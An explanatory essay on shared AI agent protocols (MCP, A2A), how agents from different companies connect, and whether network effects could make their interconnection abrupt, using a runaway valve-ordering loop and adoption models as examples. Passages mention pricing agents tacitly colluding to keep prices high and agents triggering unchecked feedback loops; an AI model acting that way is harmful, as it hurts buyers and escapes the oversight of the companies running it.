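# Shared agent protocols and the sudden interconnection of AI agents

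## What does it mean for AI agents to become interconnected abruptly?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It plans a step, acts, takes in the result and plans the next step. Most agents that businesses use today work inside one company. The question here is what happens when agents from different companies start dealing with one another, and how quickly that could happen.

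Suppose a pump manufacturer buys its valves through an agent from one software company, and the valve supplier takes orders through an agent from another. The buyer's agent asks for 2,000 valves, the supplier's agent returns a price and a delivery date, and the order goes through, even though the two software companies have had no contact. Suppose also that the buyer's agent has instructions to build up stock when prices climb, and the supplier's agent has instructions to raise prices when orders climb. Both instructions look sensible on their own, and each agent passes its own developer's tests because those tests don't include the other agent. Once the two connect, a large order raises the price, the higher price triggers a larger order, and the cycle can run all night before anyone looks at it.

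An interaction failure is a harm that arises from what agents do to one another and that testing each agent alone would not show.

### Protocols and links

Without a standard, a programmer has to write a way for each pair of agents to exchange messages. An agent protocol is a published set of message formats and steps that lets software from different developers connect without this custom code. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025, designed to let one agent find another and give it work. An A2A agent has an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists what it does and how to reach it. The valve supplier could publish an Agent Card or offer its order desk as a tool on an MCP server. Either way,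 it could add an entry to a registry, a directory where others look for servers or agents.

A link is any working channel through which one agent can affect another. This definition follows Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026). Their report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, counts structured calls, messages in ordinary language and shared file systems as links. They care most about whether a link crosses an organisation's boundary. Inside one company, somebody has authority over every agent. Between companies, a contract or a platform's rules may govern the agents, and on the open internet there may be nothing governing them.

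Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, similarly distinguish closed systems under one control from open systems that join agents from many developers. They list four requirements for open systems: standard protocols, registration and discovery, vetting of resources, and governance. Agents need only protocols and discovery to connect, so they may do so before the vetting and governance that make connections safe are in place.

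### Four stages of connection

Statements that agents "are connecting" can mean very different things, so it helps to separate four stages.

| Stage | Meaning | In the valve order | What one would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The agent supports the protocol | Both agents can handle A2A messages | Downloads, products with support |
| Reachable | Outsiders can contact it | The supplier has published an Agent Card with a live address | Public servers, registry entries |
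| Connected | It exchanges work with outside agents | Orders pass between the two companies | Traffic between organisations |
| Dependent | A business process relies on that exchange | Pump assembly halts if the orders stop | Processes with no fallback |

An agent can become compatible through a software update that its owner never notices. Connection requires a decision by two organisations, and dependence usually requires a change in how people work. The top of the table therefore contains the numbers that grow fastest and are easiest to collect, but the valve loop requires at least what the third row describes. Reid and colleagues similarly observe that a company enters a riskier setting by choosing to operate there, regardless of what its software can do.

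### Abrupt compared with what?

Interconnection is abrupt when links between different developers' agents grow faster than people can find and fix failures in how those agents interact. Two years might therefore be fast or slow, depending on whether people can fix a failure before the network has grown far beyond the size at which the failure first occurred.

A little arithmetic makes the comparison concrete. Say that the number of links doubles every T months, that D months pass between the first occurrence of a failure and its detection, and that repair takes another R months. By the end of the repair, the number of links has grown by a factor of 2^((D + R)/T). Take six months for detection and repair together. If links double every two years, the network is about 19% larger when the fix is complete. If they double every three months, it is four times as large, and most of the agents exposed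 to the fault joined after it first appeared. (These figures are only illustrative, and real growth need not be exponential.)

By this definition, the same growth rate can be abrupt for some failures and not for others. A runaway valve order shows up on an invoice, but tacit collusion, in which pricing agents settle on high prices without any agreement, may set off no alarm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through tacit collusion, among other patterns, for an electricity market. It also distinguishes sudden catastrophes from slow, large-scale erosion, and D is likely to be long for the slow kind.

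Repair also takes time. In the valve case, the two companies must first work out that the fault comes from the combination of their two rules, then agree on whose rule to change. Reid and colleagues note that investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions, and that some failures cannot be addressed by any single organisation's controls.

### The argument

The case for expecting abrupt interconnection joins a claim about adoption to a claim about failures:

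1. A shared standard cuts the cost of a link between agents from different developers.
2. Each link makes the next one more valuable.
3. Adoption therefore accelerates.
4. Failures between developers' agents show only after the agents connect.
5. So the first failures arrive when connection is already widespread.

A shared protocol saves the labour of writing code for each link, but companies still have to agree a contract, review security and decide who pays if an agent orders 20,000 unwanted valves. If those make up most of the cost, a free protocol changes little. There is some evidence for this. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination among several agents was rare. Companies kept their outward-facing agents on narrow tasks with strict guardrails, and when one agent passed a query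 to another, it was usually a single hand-off. The researchers had yet to see organisations deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Their evidence comes from conversations, not a survey, and they say they are not forecasting where this fast-moving market will end up, but the firms they consulted are the ones that would have to make the links.

**Value.** The pump manufacturer may need only five valve suppliers, and then the six-thousandth company on the network is worth nothing to it. The premise would also fail if one general model could do every job well enough that nobody needed a specialist. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that buyers will instead want many cheaper, specialised agents, because the most capable models cost too much for most tasks. That seems right, but those agents would not necessarily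 come from many developers. One company could run all the specialists itself, much as coding tools already start several worker agents for parts of a job.

Even if links between agents become more valuable as they multiply, the earliest adopters have few partners to connect with, so growth may stall before it accelerates. It may also stall when staff have to change their routines.

**Late discovery.** Developers could discover some failures early by letting their agents interact in a test market with imaginary valves. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar virtual markets, separated by barriers from the open internet and real financial systems. Other failures begin inside one agent and then spread. Reid and colleagues say this is true of many, though not all, of the failures they examine, and good tests of single agents could catch some of these. The premise of late discovery is therefore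 too strong if it applies to every failure between agents.

The claim is better supported for some failures. Tomašev and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) on collusion and failures of coordination, and Darius and colleagues call it the closest work to their own. Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its components, because it arises through their interaction. More testing of each agent alone will not find failures that are emergent in this sense.

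**Widespread connection.** The conclusion follows from the other four statements only with a further assumption. If the valve loop can occur between any two agents with those instructions, it will probably appear among the first few hundred pairs, when the network is still small. For the first failure to come late, failures must be rare for each link, require many agents, or go unnoticed for a long time. Reid and colleagues describe some failures that occur at the scale of whole populations of agents, in open environments with no central authority. Such failures might not appear during years of small trials. I think the most uncertain part of the argument is whether they matter more than ordinary failures.

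### The case for fast adoption

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to making the full argument. They discuss "patchwork AGI", the possibility that a group of agents will be able to do any task people routinely do before any single agent can. They call MCP and A2A critical enablers because isolated specialists cannot pool their skills. In their account, if the transaction costs of deploying agents stay high, the network stays sparse. If standardisation makes integration nearly frictionless, "hyper-adoption" may follow, and the agent economy may grow more complex faster than anyone can build the safety infrastructure for it.

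This statement is conditional and includes no date or growth rate. Tomašev and colleagues also give a reason for delay. Past technologies such as electricity required spending on reorganisation, which lowered measured productivity before the gains came. They also describe a second route to sudden change. Someone could introduce a better orchestrator, a program that distributes tasks among agents, into an existing network. The network's overall capability might then jump even if the number of links stayed the same.

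Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was less guarded when he wrote about Moltbook, a social network for agents, in his newsletter Import AI (2026). He predicted that such changes would come "unusually quickly and at an unusual scale", basing this partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once those models can support such agents, he argues, the owners of proprietary platforms lose control over the agents, and the supply of computing power determines how far they spread. Clark and the DeepMind researchers work for companies behind the two protocols, so they see these developments up close but also have a stake in the outcome.

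The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a more general argument for expecting rapid adoption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that sceptics look too much at the most conservative ones. As an example, it cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital deciding to adopt it.

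I think this applies only partly to links between agents. A doctor can start using a chatbot alone, but an eager buyer can order through a supplier's agent only if the supplier has one. Consumer agents are the exception, because one aggressive party can create the link alone. Reid and colleagues report that agents acting for private individuals have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Their owners need no approval from a compliance department, and the company may not have planned for agents at all.

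### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. Narayanan's slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path into four stages, which are new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and faster laboratory progress does not remove the later ones. Benefits and risks arise as AI is deployed, they argue, so people and institutions get many chances to shape the result.

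In September 2025 they restated the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". They noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also read the evidence on doctors quite differently from the AI Futures Project. A majority of doctors reported using AI, they noted, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is partly due to different definitions of use. Counts of agents can mislead in the same way if they mix compatible agents with connected ones.

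Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that products that depend on network effects, where each user gains from the presence of others, typically grow more slowly than products that are useful from the first day. They allow for exceptions such as Instagram, which reached a million users in two and a half months. But if agents need partners before they are useful, network effects will slow growth while the network is small, even if they speed it up later.

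Not all of Kapoor and Narayanan's critics dispute that AI diffuses slowly. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* argues that the two understate AI's impact, but it counts slow diffusion in safety-critical fields among their good points. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed their essay a year after it appeared, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts their view of the labour market but rejects their calm about risk because some of AI's abilities surprise even its developers.

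Their emphasis has shifted too. In the newsletter they concede that companies can now put a new capability in front of users at once, without the gradual roll-out that once gave people time to learn. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They made a larger concession in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they say that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. They recall that when malicious software first spread from computer to computer, it briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and teenagers could take down leading shopping sites. Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which in that case meant better patching, automated testing and rewards for people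 who reported flaws.

Slow diffusion still gives the valve companies real protection against an accidental loop, because both firms must first deploy agents and let them trade. It offers much less protection against someone who sets out to exploit the supplier's agent, because that person only needs to be able to reach it.

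## How does a shared protocol let agents built by strangers connect?

When two programmers connect their systems by hand, they have to agree on where to send a message, which fields it contains and how to handle errors. A protocol settles these points in advance for everyone who adopts it. The valve order from the previous section could run over either MCP or A2A.

### An MCP connection, step by step

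The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, divides a connection among a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that works with the language model, such as the pump manufacturer's purchasing program. It starts a client for each outside service, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The valve supplier runs the server, which offers tools. In the design described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host decides which connections to allow, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs and can't see into the other servers.

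Suppose the purchasing program already has the address of the supplier's server. An order then goes as follows:

1. The client sends a request that includes the protocol version it uses and the features it supports. If the server doesn't support that version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one they share.
2. The client sends `tools/list`. For each tool, the server returns a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal description of the inputs the tool accepts. The supplier might list `get_quote` and `place_order`.
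3. The language model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the inputs, for instance a part number and a quantity of 2,000.
4. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and those inputs.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result as text, as structured data or both. The host passes the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

Older guides to MCP describe a handshake at the start of every connection. In the November 2025 version, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), the client and server used it to agree on a version and exchange lists of features. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) drops the handshake and puts this information in every request. A client can still use `server/discover` to request the server's versions and features beforehand. Because each request now stands alone, any copy of the supplier's server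 can handle it, which makes it easier to serve many agents at once. Software that supports only the new method can't connect to software that supports only the old one, but developers can support both.

Because a model takes part in steps 3 and 5, these connections tolerate more mistakes than ordinary software does. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates malformed requests from errors that occur inside a tool. If the purchasing agent asks for delivery on a date that has passed, the server can return an explanation, and the model can correct the date and try again. The server can also ask for a missing detail partway through a call, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. With a conventional connector, a programmer would have had to foresee these cases, but here the model can resolve small mismatches between the two programs even if their developers have never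 spoken.

The same specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A company that wants orders to go through overnight has a reason to leave out the confirmation step.

### An A2A task, step by step

Version 1.0 of A2A dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, describes how it works. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the buyer's agent sees only an Agent Card, a task number and status reports, never the supplier's tools, memory, model or plan.

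The buyer's agent starts by fetching the Agent Card from a fixed path on the supplier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Anyone who knows the supplier's domain name can therefore look for its agent without asking the supplier where it is. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must contain the following:

- the agent's name, description and version
- the addresses where it accepts messages, with the message format and protocol version for each
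- its capabilities, such as whether it can stream updates
- the kinds of content it accepts and returns
- its skills, each with an identifier, a name, a description and tags

A card can also optionally include the name of the company that provides the agent, the login methods the agent accepts and a digital signature.

The buyer's agent reads the skills to judge whether this supplier can do the job. The supplier lists its addresses in order of preference, and the buyer's agent then takes the first one whose format it can use. If the card lists login requirements, the buyer's side needs suitable credentials before it can send any work.

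Next it sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. "Quote for 2,000 half-inch brass valves, delivered by 30 November" would do. The supplier's agent can reply directly, which suits a simple question, or it can open a task with its own identifier. A task moves through these states:

| State | In the valve order | What the buyer's agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has received the request | Wait or cancel |
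| Working | It is checking stock and prices | Wait or cancel |
| Input required | It needs to know the thread size | Send the missing detail |
| Authorisation required | It needs approval for an order on credit | Obtain approval, negotiate or refuse |
| Completed | The quote is ready | Read the result |
| Failed | The stock system broke down | Start a new task |
| Cancelled | The buyer called the job off | Start a new task |
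| Rejected | The supplier doesn't ship to that country | Try another supplier |

(The specification has a ninth state, "unspecified", which is only a technical placeholder.)

The last four states are final, and sending another message to a finished task produces an error. Until the task reaches one of those states, the buyer's agent can check it from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier's server an address to send updates to. The finished work comes back as an artifact, such as a quote in a PDF or a set of prices and dates.

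Either agent may bring in others. Suppose the supplier's agent passes part of the order to a foundry's agent, and the foundry needs approval for a special alloy. The foundry's agent marks its task "authorisation required", the supplier's agent does the same with its own task, and the request reaches the buyer, which set up one connection but now depends on a foundry it may never have heard of. Ghumare explains that approvals can pass along a chain just as work does. He adds that credentials should travel by a separate route, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them.

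### How much work does a shared protocol save?

Suppose 50 agents need to use 200 services. With custom code, each pair could need its own connector, up to 50 × 200 = 10,000 in total. With MCP, each agent needs one client implementation and each service needs one server implementation, for a total of 250. Adding another agent would require up to 200 more connectors with custom code, but only one more implementation with MCP.

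Among n agents that deal directly with each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but 100 implementations of A2A cover every pair if each agent can both send and receive work. Doubling the number of agents doubles the implementations and roughly quadruples the pairs.

These numbers count possible links, not links in use, and the saving depends heavily on how many links people want. If each of the 50 agents uses only four services, custom code requires 200 connectors, which is fewer than the 250 implementations. The two methods break even at five services per agent. For the 100 agents that deal with each other, they break even at two partners each. (This treats a connector and an implementation as equal amounts of work. Ready-made software kits for both protocols probably tilt the comparison towards the protocol.)

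At low levels of use, a shared protocol saves only a modest amount of code. It makes a bigger difference to the work of adding a partner that nobody planned for. A custom connector exists only because somebody wanted that particular link. Once the supplier has put its order desk on an MCP server, any compatible buyer can use it without new code, including buyers that start up next year. If companies later have a reason to connect, programming won't delay them.

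Some testimony suggests that this works in practice. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of the July version, Microsoft vice president Tina Schuchman credits MCP with letting Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building agents, go from dozens of integrations to thousands. Her statement is a partner's endorsement, and it doesn't show how many of the integrations customers use. But the growth fits the arithmetic, since Microsoft could add services without writing a new kind of connector for each one.

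### How agents connect through tools

An MCP tool can have another agent behind it. The supplier's `place_order` tool might be a few lines of code that write to a database, or it might pass the request to a language model that checks the foundry's schedule, negotiates the price and replies. In both cases, the buyer's agent sees a tool name, a description and a result.

The July version of MCP makes a hidden model a little harder to notice. Earlier versions had a feature called sampling, which let a server send requests to the language model on the client's side. Those requests passed through the buyer's host, where the buyer could inspect them. Model Context Protocol (2026) discourages new use of sampling and advises developers to have their servers call a model provider directly. Calls from the supplier's server to its model then bypass the buyer's host.

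A service with an A2A address may not be an agent. For example, specification.website publishes an A2A Agent Card for a service that wraps the same search functions as its MCP server. The service answers single messages and doesn't manage tasks. Because an MCP address can also have an agent behind it, counting addresses of either kind makes it harder to measure links between agents accurately.

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. Suppose 30 buyers' agents use one supplier's stock list, and each can reserve valves. When one agent reserves the last 2,000, the other 29 find none left, and some may order early the next time. The server has only 30 connections, but 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of agents can now influence each other. Each pair counts as a link even though neither agent has the other in its list of connections, so a popular shared service creates far more links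 than connections.

MCP's rule that servers can't see into each other applies only among the servers that one host uses, so it doesn't prevent this when two companies' hosts use the same server.

Shared access can be even more direct. An MCP server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can return an identifier for that data, which the agent includes in later calls. The Model Context Protocol specification advises servers with a login to check on every call that the caller has permission to use the basket. On a server without a login, anyone who has the identifier can change the basket, so the specification recommends identifiers that are hard to guess and that expire. Two agents that obtain the same identifier could fill one basket together without either company intending it.

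The runaway valve order can happen with only two tools, one for reading prices and one for placing orders. Neither agent has to know that the other exists, and the two companies may think of their tools as a price list and an order form.

Better records could help investigators trace such a loop. Model Context Protocol (2026), in its preview of the July version, standardised the labels that let a trace follow a tool call through a server to whatever that server calls next. Each company along the way still has to record the trace and share it with the others. Ghumare reports that builders already complain about requests that cross from A2A into MCP, because each layer keeps its own records.

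### What the standards leave open

Two agents may support the same protocol and still have no way to find each other. The fixed path to an Agent Card helps only a buyer who already knows the supplier's domain name. A buyer looking for any supplier of brass valves needs a registry, and A2A doesn't define a standard way to search one. A2A's *Agent Discovery* guidance also leaves it to each registry to decide how agents join. Others have started to fill this gap. API Evangelist (2026) built a catalogue of cards by checking the websites listed in an existing directory of online services. AGNTCY (2026), an agent directory project, describes a common index format for both MCP servers and A2A agents. If several incompatible registries become widely used, a buyer's agent may have to search each one separately.

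Neither standard requires a login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a detailed procedure, but support for it is optional, and an Agent Card need not list any login method. This makes sense for a weather service or a public price list, but a supplier running an order desk has to decide to require a login.

A signature on an Agent Card shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. The buyer still has to establish that the key belongs to the valve company, and then decide whether to trust that company with the work. Even a card that passes both checks can be wrong, since a supplier can sign a card promising two-day delivery when its warehouse is empty.

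Two agents can also follow the same protocol and still interpret a message differently. A protocol can check that a quantity is a whole number, but not whether the supplier counts single valves or boxes of ten. An order for 200 would pass every check on both sides and bring either 200 valves or 2,000. The sample weather tools in the MCP specification illustrate the problem. One returns "72°F" as text. Another returns the number 22.5, and only the written description of that field gives the unit as Celsius. If a developer mistakenly sent the Fahrenheit value, 72, in that field, it would pass the format check. A language model may well detect that error, since 72°C is far too hot for New York, but the wrong number of valves can look reasonable.

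Skills have the same weakness, because A2A has no shared definition of what "valve sourcing" includes. Ghumare notes that developers have to match tasks to agents with a language model or their own routing table.

Developers can also come away with different ideas of how the protocol behaves. According to Ghumare's guide, a call that sends a message waits until the task finishes or needs more input, unless the client asks for an immediate return. An undated copy of the A2A specification requires the call to return at once. The two may reflect different drafts. But a developer who follows the guide could mistake a supplier's first reply for the final quote, when the supplier, following the specification, has sent only a notice that work has begun.

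Repeated requests are a more expensive problem. Suppose the connection breaks after the supplier has accepted an order but before the buyer's agent receives the confirmation. Under the July version of MCP, the client has to resend the request under a new number. The supplier's server may treat it as a second order and ship 4,000 valves. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, TinyFish's commentary on the new version, quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency. The supplier has to build the protection itself, for example by giving each order a reference that stays the same when the agent tries again.

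### What a first connection still requires

Before the pump manufacturer's agent can place a real order, the two companies need to set up credentials, permissions and a contract. The protocols help a good deal with credentials, somewhat with permissions and hardly at all with the contract.

To get credentials under MCP, the client first sends a request without any. The server refuses it and points the client to the login service. The client then has to identify itself. The project now prefers a method in which the client's developer publishes a description of the client at a web address, and the login service reads it there. The two developers don't need to have been in touch. A browser window opens, a person at the pump manufacturer approves the access, and the client receives a token to send with each later request. The agent can keep working without new approval while the token remains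 valid.

This takes a user a minute or two, but developers need much longer to build it. In the July announcement, the Model Context Protocol project reports that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, so the messages themselves are the smaller part of the technical work. The new version tightens several login rules, which should make connections safer but gives developers more to implement.

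Permissions determine what the agent may do once it has logged in. The supplier could offer one permission to read prices and another to place orders. If the agent tries to place an order with only permission to read prices, the server can refuse and name the missing permission, and the client can ask the user for it. Someone at the pump manufacturer has to make the harder decisions, which are about business: how much the agent may spend in a day, which orders need a manager's approval and who can shut it off. The protocol can carry a permission to place orders, but somebody still has to write the code that enforces the spending limit.

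Neither standard covers the contract, which has to settle whether an order placed by an agent binds the company, who pays for a mistake, and which records count if the two sides disagree. Ghumare points out that A2A doesn't handle payment either, and that Google Cloud and PayPal are working on payment authorisation as a separate layer.

Suppose a custom connector takes five days of work, and the security review and contract take 20. A protocol that removes the need for the connector cuts the total by a fifth, from 25 days to 20, which is hardly enough to produce a rapid increase in links. But for a free public service that needs no contract and only a brief review, the connector may have been nearly all of the work, so a protocol could quickly multiply links of that kind.

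The connector arithmetic is based on pairs of agents, but a contract usually covers a pair of companies. If the manufacturer and the supplier each run 30 agents, one contract and one security review could cover all 900 pairs between them. The first link might take a month to arrange, but with the agreement in place, the other 899 could follow in an afternoon.

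## When do network effects make adoption sudden?

The pump manufacturer gains nothing from supporting A2A until some of its suppliers do, and the suppliers gain nothing until some of their buyers support it. Network effects like this can keep a useful technology from spreading at all, though people often cite them to explain why a technology spread quickly.

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked through both possibilities in 1974 while studying how a telephone company could launch a video calling service. Schmalensee (2011) reprints Rohlfs's paper in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* and argues in an introduction that it fits internet services better than most later theory. The customers in Rohlfs's model rented their equipment and could leave at any time, much as website users can.

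### A small model of adoption

In the simplest version of Rohlfs's model, users care how many others have joined but not who they are. The model can also describe companies deciding whether to support an agent protocol.

Let n be the share of companies that have adopted the protocol, and let p be the cost of adopting it. Companies differ in how much they would gain from having partners, so give each one a type t, with types spread evenly from 0 to 1. A company of type t gains t × n, and it adopts if this is at least p. That means every company with t of at least p/n wants to adopt, which is a share 1 − p/n of them all. Adoption stops changing when the share that wants the protocol equals the share that has it:

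n = 1 − p/n, which gives p = n(1 − n)

The product n(1 − n) is never larger than 0.25, so no level of adoption can last if the cost is higher than that. At lower costs there are two solutions. The smaller is the critical mass, the share above which adoption sustains itself and below which it falls back. The larger is the level at which adoption settles.

| Cost p | Critical mass | Stable level above it |
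|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | None | None |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If the cost is 0.16 and 21% of companies have adopted, starting with those that gain the most, then 24% want the protocol. Once those companies have it, 33% want it, and the following rounds bring 51%, 69%, 77% and 79%, before adoption levels off at about 80%. If adoption starts two percentage points lower, at 19%, only 16% want to keep the protocol. Once they are the only ones left, nobody wants it, and adoption falls to zero.

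At a cost of 0.30, the network collapses even if every company starts with the protocol. Seventy percent of companies would keep using it if all the others did, but the other 30% leave. That makes the protocol less valuable to the rest, and adoption falls further, to 57%, 48%, 37%, 19% and finally zero.

Now suppose that a shared standard cuts the cost from 0.30 to 0.16. Adoption of 80% becomes possible, but if nobody has adopted yet, nobody will, because a company with no partners gains nothing from adopting, however low the cost. The argument for abrupt interconnection relies on adoption accelerating because each link makes the next one more valuable. In this model, adoption accelerates that way only above the critical mass.

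The model also doesn't specify how quickly adoption happens, because Rohlfs assumes only that dissatisfied users eventually change their minds. Adoption takes six rounds to get from 21% to 79%. That is six weeks if companies reconsider every week and six years if they reconsider once a year, when they set their software budgets. A jump between two levels of adoption can therefore be slow enough for people to find and repair failures along the way.

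### What carries adoption past the critical mass?

A seller can subsidize early users. Rohlfs considers giving the service away to a selected group for a limited time, or charging a low introductory price that rises as more people join. He warns that with free service, "half measures are worse than useless", because a network that ends up just short of the critical mass shrinks back to zero and the seller loses the money it spent.

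Starting with small groups is cheaper. Most people call a few contacts much more often than they call anyone else, so two people who want to talk to each other may both find a service worth having even if nobody else uses it. Rohlfs thinks this largely explains how the telephone got started, because telephones sold well even when they were all connected by private lines between fixed points. Schmalensee points out that Facebook used a similar approach when it launched through universities. The pump manufacturer and its five valve suppliers could adopt A2A together without waiting for other companies.

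If small groups deal only with their own members, each group has its own critical mass. Ten separate industries could settle into as many as 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of adoption, depending on which ones reach critical mass. If they reach it at different times, total adoption could rise smoothly even though adoption jumps within each industry.

Small groups have a drawback too. Rohlfs describes a population where each person joins only if three of their five main contacts have joined. This network is stable when either everyone or nobody has joined. One enthusiastic pair can't start it, so someone has to sign up a cluster of contacts.

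A product that is useful on its own may spread without subsidy or coordination. *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994) includes such a stand-alone value in its model. Suppose a company of type t gains t × (n + 0.2), so that the protocol is worth something even to a company with no partners. At a cost of 0.21, no company adopts first. At 0.19, 5% do, and adoption then rises to 24%, 57% and 75% in the next rounds, on its way to 81%. A small fall in cost is therefore enough to cause a large jump in adoption.

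MCP has stand-alone value because a company can use an MCP server to connect its own agents to its own database, even if no outsider ever uses the server. But a company that adopts MCP for this reason has reached only compatibility, the first of the four stages of connection, and has no link to anyone else's agents. Stand-alone value can therefore explain a jump in downloads without a jump in links between companies.

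Buyers' expectations can increase adoption, as a subsidy can. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, assume that buyers guess how large each network will become before they buy, and look for outcomes in which those guesses are correct. When rival products don't work together, there can be several such outcomes. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and that seller does dominate. When all products are compatible, the model has only one such outcome, and sales are above zero, partly because some buyers want the product even without other users.

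Economides and Himmelberg go further and assume that users always reach the largest network that a given price can support. They also define critical mass differently, as the smallest network that can last at some price. In the small model above, critical mass is 50% adoption, at a cost of 0.25. Under their assumption, adoption jumps from zero to 50% when the cost falls to 0.25. Rohlfs's users respond only to the network they see, so adoption stays at zero. A forecast that falling costs alone will make adoption sudden therefore depends heavily on how well thousands of companies can coordinate their expectations.

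### Why companies wait and why they rush

Companies may wait even when they would all gain from switching to a new standard. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation*, showed that an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when firms have incomplete information, which they call "excess inertia". This doesn't happen when firms have identical preferences and complete information, because each firm knows that the others will follow if it switches.

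Suppose the pump manufacturer gains $10,000 by adopting A2A if its main supplier follows, and loses $20,000 if the supplier doesn't. It should go first only if it thinks the chance that the supplier will follow is above two-thirds. If the supplier faces the same choice and both companies put the chance at 50%, neither adopts, even though both would gain if they both did. These two companies could probably solve the problem with a phone call, but thousands of companies can't all call each other. They have to rely on public announcements of support, which are easy to make and may not lead to any working connections.

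Existing systems can either slow the move to a new standard or speed it up. If the standard spreads gradually, companies that switch early lose easy contact with everyone still on the old system, which gives each company a reason to wait. Once many have switched, those still on the old system risk being stranded and have a reason to hurry, even if the old system suited them well.

Announcing a future product can also delay adoption of a current one. *A Short Survey of Network Economics* (Shy, 2010) cites Dranove and Gandal's finding that the early announcement of DIVX, a competing disc format, temporarily slowed DVD adoption. A company that expects a new version of an agent protocol to break its code has a similar reason to delay adopting the current version.

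### What happened with fax machines

Fax machines are a useful test because they had little value without other fax machines, and makers had agreed on a common standard by the late 1970s. According to Economides and Himmelberg, the average American price was above $2,000 in the early 1980s. It fell to about $500 by 1985 and about $250 by 1987. There were still fewer than a million machines in 1983. Sales then more than doubled in 1987 and more than doubled again in 1988. By the early 1990s the country had somewhere between 7.6 million and 10 million machines. (Their paper gives both figures, for 1992 and 1991 respectively, and the lower one allows for machines that wore out.)

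The steepest fall in prices came before the surge in sales, so price alone doesn't explain the timing. Economides and Himmelberg attribute much of the surge to feedback, as people bought machines because others had them or soon would. But they point out that buyers had good reason to wait while prices were falling. Suppose a $500 machine will cost $100 less next year. At the 20% discount rate they use, buying it now costs $200 for one year's use, made up of $100 in interest and $100 in forgone savings. Once the price settles at $250, a year's use costs only $50 in interest. Part of the surge may have come from people who had been waiting for prices to stop falling, which would make fax machines a less pure case of network effects.

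Their statistical estimates are consistent with a network effect but are a poor guide to its size. They have only 14 or 15 annual observations and warn that their standard errors are "grossly misleading" with such a small sample. The estimates imply that doubling the number of machines would make each one at least twelve times as valuable to its owner. They find this troubling, and an alternative version still implies nearly a sixfold increase.

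The timing is more informative for agents. Sales surged most of a decade after the common standard appeared. Economides and Himmelberg also show that when people buy durable equipment over several years, the sudden jump predicted by the theory becomes a "continuous but steep" increase. Agent protocols could spread faster because they are software, so nobody has to buy a machine, but adopters would still need the security reviews and contracts described in the previous section.

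Economides and Himmelberg (1995), in *Critical Mass and Network Size with Application to the US Fax Market*, argue that even a competitive market doesn't deliver the best outcome, because a company that joins a network counts only its own benefit and ignores the benefit to everyone it can now reach. A slow start therefore doesn't prove that a network would have been worthless.

### How agent protocols differ from telephones

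A2A resembles the telephone, since any agent can both send and receive work. MCP has two sides, because agents gain from having more servers and servers gain from having more agents. In one respect this makes adoption easier to start, since a push on one side can be enough. Suppose companies that offer services face a cost of 0.16 and value the share of agents that support MCP in the same way as before. If 80% of agents add support at once, then 1 − 0.16/0.80 = 80% of those companies will want to run a server, even if none did the day before. A few agent makers could provide this push by updating software already in use.

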